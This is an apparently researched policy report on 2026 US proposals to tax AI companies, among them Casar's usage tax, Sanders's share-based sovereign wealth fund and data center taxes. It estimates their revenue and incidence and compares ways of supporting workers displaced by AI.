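Casar accepts that the tax may slow the adoption of AI, which he calls "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers more time to adapt. He answers the objection that the tax would help China by saying he does not want a race in which workers in both countries lose. He would accept some risk that American companies fall behind, but he doesn't say whether they would. He also says he would rather prepare for a jobs crisis that never comes than be unprepared for one that does.

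Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in the press release that the tax will raise little revenue if the technology industry is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That is true only if AI companies' revenue depends on replacing people. If AI companies earn a lot by making nurses and programmers more productive, the tax will raise a lot too, and part of that money may come out of those workers' gains.

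### A tax paid in shares

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would require large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares, not cash. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the public owns through its government. The bill is based on an idea from the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result.

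The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires each company to issue new shares until the Treasury holds 50% of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 new ones for the government, making 200 in all. The company would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would bear the cost. An investor who owned 10 of the original shares would still have 10, but her stake would fall from 10% of the company to 5%, or from $100 billion to $50 billion if the company was worth $1 trillion.

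Although Sanders describes the tax as one-time, the company would owe more shares whenever it issued new ones, including shares it used to pay staff. Suppose a company worth $90 billion, half of it owned by the public fund, raises $10 billion from new investors, who expect $10 billion in shares. The company is now worth $100 billion, and the fund must again hold half, so its stake rises from $45 billion to $50 billion. The earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $45 billion to $40 billion. Companies would probably borrow more instead of issuing shares, and those that could not borrow would invest less.

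Unlike Casar's tax, this one would barely affect the price of AI, so an employer choosing between a worker and an AI service would face roughly the same costs as before. The bill would share the gains from automation but do little to slow it, unless AI companies invested less or the government used its votes to restrain them.

### Where the $1,000 a person would come from

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus the cost of running it. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion. Divided among about 342 million people, it comes to $1,023 each, or about $4,100 for a family of four.

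The law would not guarantee these payments, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead. The payments would go to everyone, whether or not they had lost work. If Congress gave the whole $350 billion to the 17 million people who would be unemployed at a 10% rate, each would get about $20,500.

A fund worth $7 trillion requires companies worth about $14 trillion, because the government would own half of them. Early reports suggested a much smaller group. Two weeks before the bill appeared, Fortune (2026) described a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) still named only those three in September. If each were worth $1 trillion, the fund would hold $1.5 trillion and pay out $75 billion a year, or about $220 a person.

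The bill actually covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in annual receipts from one or more of four activities:

- AI data centers;
- computing equipment for AI, including chips, servers, networking equipment and data storage;
- developing, distributing or selling AI models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
- advanced robots for commercial or industrial use.

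Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) concluded that the government would get half of everything "from Amazon to Nvidia to Microsoft to SpaceX". That is slightly overstated, because companies with other businesses would first have to separate them, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. The $14 trillion estimate is still plausible, since Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was alone worth more than $5 trillion in October 2025. Sanders's summary doesn't list the companies or their values, so nobody can check the estimate precisely. The estimate also assumes that the tax would not reduce the companies' total value. If investors valued the companies 30% lower because the government was taking control, the annual payment would be about $720 a person.

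The fund would also need cash for its payouts, and the bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of its shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling, although the wording may only mean that nobody can force the fund to sell. Without sales, the money would have to come mainly from dividends, which AI companies don't typically pay (Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). A company can't pay a dividend only to the fund if private shareholders hold the same kind of share. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would therefore have to pay out $700 billion, half of it to private shareholders. Companies that are losing money could do that only by borrowing or cutting investment.

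If the fund could sell shares, paying out 5% a year without dividends would shrink the public stake from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The fund could keep its value in dollars if share prices rose by a little over 5% a year, but the government would gradually lose its votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a stake this large leaves room for regular sales without a loss of influence, and that the government could also borrow against the shares. Borrowing would avoid a sale, but the fund would owe interest, and if share prices fell, it would have less money to repay its debts.

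### Legal and practical objections

The most likely legal challenge is over whether Congress has the power to impose such a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population, which is nearly impossible for a tax on AI companies. Excise taxes are exempt from this rule. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, but the amount depends on the company's value, not on how much AI it sells, so a court could decide that it is a tax on property. Shareholders might also argue that the government was taking half of their property without paying for it, although courts rarely accept that argument against a genuine tax.

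Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court treated the shells as ordinary goods, and the two professors argue that shares are no different. Unlike shells, however, shares carry voting rights. The case supports the idea that people can pay a tax in something other than money. It doesn't settle whether the proposed tax is a direct tax, because the rule about dividing direct taxes by population applies to Congress and not to Maryland.

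The bill's most unusual provision would let a commission vote half of the shares in every covered company. The commission would have seven members, no more than four of them from one party, and would choose as many board members as its votes allowed. Half of the votes is enough to block any decision that needs a majority, and with the support of even a few private shareholders, the commission could win most shareholder votes. The board members it chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and courts could not hold them liable for doing so.

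American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that these board members would have the same goals at competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. For example, if the public board members at three AI companies all voted to delay a new model on safety grounds, it would be hard to tell whether they had coordinated. The think tank also expects companies to use their connection with the government to win contracts and keep rivals out. The commission would have to publish its votes, which would make some of this visible.

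Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, sees the control as the main attraction. He thinks advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify it, and would like the government to hold a golden share, a special share with extra powers over important decisions. But he warns that voters may blame the government for harm caused by companies it partly owns. Politicians will also find it harder to pass safety rules that lower AI share prices once every household receives an annual payment that depends on those prices, which may be just as serious a danger.

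Axios asks whether the tax would hurt the ordinary people it is meant to help, since pension funds and retirement accounts own many of these shares. Some people would lose money. A $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,500 per person, which is roughly what someone with $41,000 invested in the covered companies would lose. People with less than $41,000 invested would gain more than they lost if the fund kept its value and shared the benefits equally. Most Americans have less than that in these companies, but a retired couple with a large index fund might have more.

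Companies would find it difficult to separate their AI businesses within the 90 days the bill allows. A software company that has put AI into every product has no obvious way to separate its AI business from the rest. The separated AI company could not share directors, financing or joint ventures with a company outside the industry, and an entity with any other business could not hold it. Read literally, the restriction on who can hold an AI company could force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic.

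The bill's introductory findings state that Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders's summary links this to the October 2025 paper, whose ideas Anthropic did not necessarily endorse.

### Plans from four other senators

Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would help displaced workers more directly. He introduced the bill on 24 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The largest technology companies would pay three new taxes, on digital advertising revenue, on AI use (measured by the data that AI generates), and on AI companies' excess profits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the general budget and repay it over time.

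Part of the money would raise unemployment insurance to at least 75% of a person's former wage for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $80,000 a year would get $30,000 over that period. The starting money could pay for a million such claims in full, and would cover more if the states kept paying their usual share. The fund would also support small businesses and paid routes into jobs that rely on human judgment, trust and physical presence. With three taxes, the revenue depends less on any one of them, but each tax needs its own definitions. Officials would have to decide how much profit counts as excess, and an advertising tax would collect money from companies whether or not their AI displaced anyone.

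The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) sets out Wyden's plan to tax data center operators a "low single-digit" percentage of their revenue. Internet infrastructure, small local operators and small in-house computing departments would be exempt. For all but the largest companies, the tax would also exempt equipment in place before 2024. For example, a data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax.

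The plan includes a way to tax companies that use their data centers for their own AI and so have no sales to report. The government would total a large data center's annual costs, including part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and add a typical profit. If the costs were $1 billion and the added profit 20%, the company would owe tax on at least $1.2 billion. At a rate of 2%, the tax would be at least $24 million. This would cover AI that companies build for themselves, which a tax on token sales would miss. But it would also tax computing unrelated to AI, such as a film service in the same building.

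Wyden would also stop new data centers from deducting the full cost of their equipment in the first year. The Tax Foundation objects that this would complicate the tax code, draw arbitrary distinctions between industries, and possibly drive AI investment abroad. The risk of losing investment is real. The plan covers data centers in space but leaves open how to tax foreign data centers that serve American customers. Wyden's staff asked for comments on how to spend the money, but he would give priority to people whom AI harms economically.

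Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that Warren, in a May 2026 opinion article in Time, suggested an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. Energy use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. A charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a 100-megawatt data center running all year about $8.8 million. But like a tax on computing power, an energy tax would collect less per task as chips became more efficient. Warren would spend the revenue on a much wider set of goals than support for displaced workers, including health care and education, and she would add a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations.

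Schatz planned two bills, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). One would tax AI companies' revenue at rates that rise with the amount, and companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profit. A $100 million tax would therefore cost a profitable company the full $100 million, instead of the $79 million it would cost if the company could deduct it at the 21% corporate rate. The money would pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and would subsidize state and local governments that hire displaced workers.

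His other bill would start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Federal grant programs, lenders and regulators would then have to prioritize employment, but the tax would not change. The 5.5% trigger is far lower than Anthropic's threshold for new taxes. Unemployment would probably pass it in the main version of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, though not in the "substantial" one.

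### Prospects in the new Congress

These plans had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress elected in 2024. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Casar's went to the House Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, and gained one more sponsor, Representative Ro Khanna, two weeks later. In late September, neither Sanders nor Kelly had a cosponsor.

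Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so Casar, Sanders and Kelly will have to reintroduce theirs. Tax bills must also formally begin in the House, so Sanders and Kelly would need a House partner or would have to add their taxes to a House bill.

The change of control does not make an AI tax likely, because President Donald Trump can veto any bill until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has said he likes the idea of public ownership of AI companies, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that his administration prefers a voluntary arrangement to Sanders's tax. Some Republicans are open to discussing a tax, including Senator Josh Hawley, who called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad". Senator Mike Rounds, also a Republican, warned that a tax would slow American AI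 development and send it to other countries.

Democrats have other priorities too. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) adds data center development to the subjects in its title but does not list an AI tax. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) also describes plans for data center laws. These plans may help Wyden, who is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee and could attach his tax to a wider data center bill. His staff promised a draft of the legislation for the fall.

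| Plan | Stage after the November 2026 elections | Closest idea in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Casar: tax on tokens or revenue | Introduced in August; must be reintroduced in 2027 | Levy on AI use, measured by tokens or revenue |
| Sanders: tax paid in shares | Introduced in June; must be reintroduced in 2027 | Publicly owned investment fund |
| Kelly: taxes on AI use, excess profits and digital advertising | Introduced in September; must be reintroduced in 2027 | Levy on AI use; tax on the digital sector |
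| Wyden: tax on data center revenue | White paper from August | Levy on AI use, measured by compute |
| Warren: tax on data center energy | Opinion article from May | No direct match; compute is closest |
| Schatz: tax on AI revenue | Plan announced in February | Levy on AI use, measured by revenue |

None of the six relies on a capital gains tax or a broad consumption tax, the two taxes on Anthropic's list that don't require defining AI or the digital sector. The senators and representatives also want to tax AI companies for purposes that Anthropic would fund from the ordinary budget. For example, Anthropic recommends paying unemployment insurance for longer when unemployment is about 10%, without a new tax, while Kelly would tax technology companies to increase the payments at any level of unemployment.

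Some bills that contain no AI tax are closer to what Anthropic recommends for now. Osmonbekov describes a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators that would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Another, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Unlike the AI tax bills, these two had bipartisan support before the election.

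## How much a tax would raise, and who would bear it

At 3%, the rate Amodei suggested in 2025, a tax would raise $3 billion a year for each $100 billion of annual AI sales, as long as it didn't reduce those sales. AI revenue is growing so fast that estimates of AI sales go out of date within months, but the figures for late 2026 show roughly what such a tax could pay for.

### What 3% would raise today

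Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026, in the registration statement required to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives its revenue for July to September as $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total $67.8 billion, and a 3% tax on that revenue would raise about $2 billion.

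Anthropic also reports a run rate, an estimate of its yearly revenue at its latest pace. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, which would yield $2.4 billion in tax. One busy month can inflate this figure, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

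OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so its figures come from press reports. Its revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, a 3% tax on revenue would raise about $1.5 billion a year from OpenAI and $3.9 billion from the two companies together.

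Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) notes that Anthropic counts what customers spend on its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI sometimes records only the part it receives. In the earlier example of a $100 sale on which the cloud company keeps $20, a developer could report either $100 or $80. If it reports $80 and the cloud company reports the full $100, adding the two would count a $100 purchase as $180 of AI revenue.

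A tax on the final customer's payment would raise $3 from this purchase regardless of how the companies recorded their revenue. A tax on each company's reported revenue could raise from $0.60 to $5.40, depending on which companies had to pay and what they counted as revenue. Adding cloud companies' AI revenue to that of Anthropic and OpenAI would overstate the tax base, because some customer payments would be counted twice.

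Estimates of the wider market by the research firms Omdia and Gartner differ widely. Omdia expects worldwide AI software revenue to exceed $200 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Software Revenue to Top $200 Billion in 2026, Omdia Forecasts* (2026). Gartner forecast in July that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms, according to 金融界's *Gartner预测：全球AI模型和平台市场2026年将增长63.4%* (2026). Only about $28 billion of that was for generative AI models, the type behind Claude and ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Gartner must have used a much narrower definition, underestimated the growth, or both.

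The largest estimate, from Bernstein and Cummings (2026) in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, is that companies need an extra $2.4–3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. They put this at five to six times what companies earn now on the most generous assumptions, which implies current revenue of roughly $500 billion.

| Tax base | Worldwide sales per year | Revenue at 3% |
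|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October pace | $81 billion | $2.4 billion |
| OpenAI, November pace | $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Both companies | $131 billion | $3.9 billion |
| AI models and platforms (Gartner) | $64 billion | $1.9 billion |
| AI software (Omdia) | $200 billion | $6 billion |
| Broadest definition | About $500 billion | About $15 billion |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added together to get the total AI market. They also include sales worldwide, while a US tax based on the customer's location would apply only to sales to customers in the US. If those customers accounted for 60% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales, the $3.9 billion would fall to $2.4 billion.

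An official estimate would be lower still. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the revenue from bills for Congress, assumes that an excise tax reduces income and payroll tax receipts by roughly a fifth to a quarter of what it raises, because the money comes out of profits or pay. On that assumption, a tax that collected $3.9 billion would increase total federal revenue by about $3 billion.

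Official forecasts for a new kind of tax can also be too low. In 2020, the UK introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The National Audit Office found that the tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30% more than forecast, and that five corporate groups paid roughly 90% of it.

For comparison, Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The companies will pay some of that later, because expensing mostly delays tax. Even so, cutting these breaks by a tenth would raise about twice as much as a 3% tax on everything Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

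### What the money could pay for

Paying $20,000 a year to each of one million displaced workers would cost $20 billion a year. To raise that with a 3% tax, the government would need to tax $667 billion of annual sales, about five times what Anthropic and OpenAI sell together. At the two companies' current sales pace, the tax would support about 197,000 people.

Unemployment insurance costs more because a deep slump affects far more people. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million people would be out of work, 10 million more than in October 2026. If half of the 17 million were receiving benefits at any time, at roughly the national average of $500 a week, the benefits would cost $221 billion a year. The additional 10 million people would account for $130 billion of that, which is the fairer comparison because states already collect payroll taxes to fund ordinary unemployment benefits.

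A basic income of $12,000 a year for about 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year. To raise that much, a 3% tax would have to apply to $108 trillion of annual sales, more than three times US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

The last column in the table below assumes AI sales of $3 trillion a year, about what Bernstein and Cummings think companies need by 2030. They doubt that sales will reach that level by then.

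| Program | Cost per year | Sales needed at 3% | Growth needed from $131 billion | Tax rate needed on $131 billion | Tax rate needed on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 each for 1 million workers | $20 billion | $667 billion | 5 times | 15% | 0.7% |
| Unemployment insurance for 10 million more people | $130 billion | $4.3 trillion | 33 times | 99% | 4.3% |
| Unemployment insurance for all 17 million | $221 billion | $7.4 trillion | 56 times | 169% | 7.4% |
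| Basic income of $12,000 | $3.24 trillion | $108 trillion | 824 times | 2,473% | 108% |

If the two companies' sales doubled every year, a 3% tax could support the million workers in a little over two years and cover the additional unemployment insurance in about five. Doubling every year is fast, but Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster. It rose by 47% in a single quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

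Growth in AI sales can't make a 3% tax large enough to fund a basic income. If the government taxes each final sale once, the tax can't raise much more than 3% of GDP, even if Americans spend all their money on AI. In today's economy that is just under $1 trillion. The net cost of a basic income would be lower than $3.24 trillion, because the government could cut other benefits and recover some of the money from people with high incomes. Even if this reduced the cost by two-thirds, a 3% tax would need $36 trillion of sales to cover it. A basic income on this scale needs a much higher rate, a much broader tax, or both.

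In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take transfers of about 9% of GDP. A 3% tax on AI sales could cover at most a third of that, no matter how much the economy grew.

Tax revenue may also grow more slowly than AI use because prices are falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although higher usage more than offset the loss. If the price of a service that replaces a worker falls from $20,000 to $5,000, a 3% tax on it falls from $600 to $150, but the worker still needs as much support as before.

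### Who ends up paying

Casar wants to levy the tax "on AI providers, not consumers". But Congress can't determine who ultimately bears the cost, which economists call the tax's incidence, by choosing who sends the money to the government. An AI company may raise its prices, and its business customers may then raise theirs.

In a competitive market, the incidence depends on how easily buyers and sellers can walk away. Economists measure this with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price they receive rises by 1%. For a small tax, where both elasticities are positive numbers:

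buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The formula holds because buyers and sellers must trade the same amount. If a tax of t percent raises the buyers' price by p percent, sellers receive t − p percent less. Buyers cut their purchases by p times the demand elasticity, and sellers cut their output by t − p times the supply elasticity. Setting the two cuts equal and solving for p gives the formula.

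If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 3/4 of the tax. On a $20,000 AI service, a 3% tax is $600, so the customer pays $20,450 and the AI company keeps $19,850. The customer's price rises by 2.25%, and sales fall by the same percentage. With the same elasticities, raising $20 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI would take a rate of about 18%, not the 15% in the table, because the tax would reduce their sales.

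These elasticities are only illustrative. Nobody has good estimates for AI services, but there is some evidence about supply. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost it much more than its long-term ones. This suggests that suppliers can't expand quickly at a constant cost. If the supply elasticity were only 0.5, buyers would bear a third of the tax and sellers two-thirds.

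Over several years, companies can build more or fewer data centers depending on how profitable the business is, so supply responds more strongly to price than it does in the short run. AI companies might therefore absorb much of a new tax at first and pass more of it on to buyers later.

The formula also assumes many competing sellers, but a few companies dominate the market for the most capable models, and a company with market power may pass less of a tax on to its customers. In the textbook case with constant costs and a straight demand curve, a monopolist passes on half of a tax, while competing companies pass on all of it.

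The sellers' share falls partly on shareholders, who include Amazon, Alphabet, the founders and staff. Some of it may fall on chipmakers and data center owners, if weaker demand lowers the prices they can charge. Buyers may also pass on their share. A bank that pays more for AI could charge its customers more or give smaller raises to employees whom the AI makes more productive, or it could accept lower profits.

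Casar's op-ed also suggests taxing AI use by big corporations at a higher rate than use by individuals. This would protect households better than making providers file the return, although households could still pay indirectly through the prices of other goods. Providers would have to tell the two kinds of customer apart, which is easy when a corporation has a contract but harder when an employee uses a personal account at work.

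### What companies did after similar taxes

Technology companies openly passed on much of the cost of Europe's digital services taxes. When the UK introduced its 2% tax, Amazon raised the fees it charges British sellers by 2%, and Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown in the UK. Google added 5% in Austria, where the tax was 5%, and 2% in France and Spain, where it was 3%.

A company can add a surcharge like these and still bear the tax itself. Google sells most of its advertisements by auction, so an advertiser willing to pay €1.05 for a click can respond to a 5% surcharge by bidding €1. If every advertiser does this, Google bears the whole tax. Amazon's sellers could not lower their fees by bidding less, so Amazon's fee increase is better evidence that a tax was passed on. Some of those sellers probably raised their own prices.

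Before France's tax took effect, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that consumers would bear about 55% of it, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large technology companies 5%. A technology industry association commissioned the forecast.

Researchers have measured the effect of local taxes on soft drinks more directly, because they can compare shops inside and outside the taxed area. Christina Roberto and colleagues studied Philadelphia's tax of 1.5 cents per ounce, which began in 2017. The share of the tax passed on to customers varied from 43% at supermarkets to 58% at large discount stores and slightly more than 100% at pharmacies. Sales of taxed drinks at the city's chain stores fell by 51%, but about a quarter of the lost sales moved to shops just outside the city, where customers could avoid the tax.

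### Cheap models and foreign competition

Businesses can avoid a tax on AI services by running an open-weight model themselves or using a foreign service that doesn't pay the tax. These alternatives make demand for taxed services more elastic, because customers can switch without giving up AI. If the demand elasticity in the earlier example rises from 1 to 5, the buyers' share of the tax falls from 75% to 37.5%, and the AI company bears $375 of the $600. Sales of taxed services fall by 5.6% instead of 2.25%, so the government collects less.

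AI companies therefore have more to lose from a tax that exempts some of their competitors than from one that covers everyone. If every supplier to American customers had to pay, customers could avoid the tax only by using less AI or running their own models, so the companies could pass more of it on to them. A higher rate would lead more businesses to run their own models.

Opponents also warn that a tax would weaken American companies in competition with China. Whether it would depends largely on where the tax applies. A tax on American data centers raises the cost of every answer they produce, including those sold abroad. A tax based on the customer's location treats American and Chinese suppliers equally, because both pay it on sales in the United States but not on sales in, for example, Brazil.

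That reply applies better to companies that sell AI than to companies that buy it. An American call center would pay more for AI than a competitor in Canada, though the difference would be small at a low tax rate. If AI accounts for 5% of a company's costs and suppliers pass on all of a 3% tax, its total costs rise by 0.15%. With an 18% tax, they would rise by 0.9%, which could matter in an industry with thin margins.

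A tax would also leave AI companies less money for research. A 3% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $509 million, about a fifth of its $2.46 billion adjusted operating profit, which excludes costs such as pay in shares. Anthropic would lose that much only if it couldn't pass on any of the tax. Competition and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and it still grew by 47%. Dina reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, which a 3% tax would have increased by as much as $300 million.

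The objection is much stronger at high rates. A 15% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $2.54 billion, more than the company's adjusted operating profit. The rate that could support a million displaced workers today is therefore high enough to affect how much AI companies invest, unless customers bear most of the tax.

Casar wants the tax partly to slow adoption, but a 3% rate would slow it very little, because $600 in tax won't deter an employer that saves $60,000 a year by replacing a worker. A rate high enough to change many such decisions would also raise costs for American companies whose foreign rivals automate freely. The tax would do more to protect jobs that have to stay near the customer, such as hospital reception, than jobs an employer can move abroad, such as software testing.

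### Raising money or slowing automation

If a tax stops an employer from automating a job, the government collects nothing from that job, so no single rate can both raise the most revenue and protect the most jobs. Suppose AI could do one million jobs, and employers' yearly savings per job, after paying for the AI, are spread evenly from zero to $60,000. Employers automate a job only if the saving exceeds the tax.

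| Tax per automated job | Jobs automated | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 990,000 | $0.6 billion |
| $10,000 | 833,000 | $8.3 billion |
| $30,000 | 500,000 | $15 billion |
| $50,000 | 167,000 | $8.3 billion |
| $60,000 | 0 | $0 |

The tax raises the most money at $30,000, where it prevents half of the automation. A higher tax saves more jobs but raises less money.

The lower revenue may still be enough, because fewer people need help. Taxes of $10,000 and $50,000 a job raise the same amount, but the higher one leaves a fifth as many displaced workers to share it. Lower revenue is a problem if Congress has promised the money for something whose cost doesn't fall when fewer workers are displaced, such as a payment to every adult. The higher tax also has an economic cost, since it prevents employers from making changes that would have saved them up to $50,000 a job.

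In this example, paying each displaced worker $20,000 from a tax on automated jobs alone would require a charge of $20,000 per job, which would double the price of a $20,000 AI service. A 3% tax would collect only $600 from that service. The other $19,400 would have to come from taxing about $647,000 of AI sales that displaced nobody, such as sales to students, scientists and companies that use AI to help their staff. A low tax on all AI use is therefore more like an insurance scheme that every AI user pays into than a charge on employers who replace people.

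Congress could set a low rate at first and raise it if displacement got worse. Casar's model for this is the Universal Service Fund, which collects a fee from telephone companies to subsidize service for low-income households and others. The government adjusts the fee every quarter to raise the amount the fund needs.

The fund's history shows the risk in this approach. Telephone companies generally add the fee to their customers' bills. The fee applies to revenue from interstate and international calls, which shrank as people switched to internet services that don't pay it. The rate rose from about 6% of that revenue in 2000 to more than 30% in the 2020s. AI revenue is growing, so an AI tax would not have this problem soon. But if businesses moved to models they ran themselves, the government would have to charge the remaining customers more, which would give them more reason to leave.

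## How the money would reach people who lose work

Before the government can pay displaced workers, it has to decide who qualifies. It could pay only people who lost their jobs to AI, which may seem fairer if AI companies fund the program, or it could pay anyone who is out of work. For 60 years, the United States limited one aid program to workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and that limit excluded many of the people Congress wanted to help.

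### Proving the cause of a layoff

Trade Adjustment Assistance accepted workers from 1962 to 2022. Laid-off workers, or their union, employer or state workforce agency, filed a petition with the Department of Labor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), the department then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If it had, the workers covered by the petition could apply to their state for benefits. These included free training and, for workers in training, weekly payments that continued after unemployment insurance ended, for up to 130 weeks in total.

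It is hard to say what caused a layoff when a factory has old machinery, has just lost its biggest customer and also faces cheap imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how much the decision depended on who was making it. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions for trade adjustment aid they received in the program's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 the government approved nearly 700,000 workers. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81% to below 15%.

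Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help. Competition from China may have eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

Researchers disagree about how much the program helped the people it did reach. In a 2012 evaluation, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people. After four years, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings but had not made up for the pay they lost while training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

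Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached the opposite conclusion. He used the fact that some investigators approved far more petitions than others did from the same industry, so chance partly determined which workers got help. Workers who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 of income during training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman's method better separates the program's effect from differences between the people who joined and those who didn't, and he followed workers for longer. The program's main failure was probably that it reached so few people.

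Mittal and Manning want to adapt this model for automation. In 2021, the trade program spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. At that cost, the $700 million a year they suggest as a starting point would help about 34,000 people. The program would grow or shrink with the pace of displacement.

In an earlier sketch, *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, Manning (2025) proposed aiming the help at workers in high-risk occupations. The Century Foundation has also proposed using a list of affected occupations to certify job losses from automation. A list would spare officials from investigating every layoff. But it would cover some people who lost work for other reasons, such as a translator whose employer closed because the owner retired, and miss some who lost work to AI, such as a warehouse planner if planners weren't on the list.

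AI is also harder to trace than imports, because customs officials record what enters the country but nobody keeps comparable records of AI use. A translation agency might lay people off because its clients have switched to a chatbot, even though the agency uses no AI. New York now requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to OnLabor, a blog about labor law. If benefits depended on that disclosure, employers could control whether their former staff received them by choosing whether to blame AI.

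In GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace. A program for people who lose jobs would also miss graduates who never get one, and the payroll evidence suggests that young people have been hit hardest so far.

### Support regardless of the cause

Equitable Growth concludes that most help should be available to anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. Otherwise, a well-paid programmer displaced by AI could receive much more than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. The think tank would add support for workers with unusual difficulties and presume that people in high-risk occupations qualify, so they could get help without much paperwork.

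One argument for targeting is political. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the vote for the president's party in 2004 more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had turned down more applicants for trade assistance. Voters may want the government to recognize a particular harm and help with it, but they may also resent being promised such help and then refused it.

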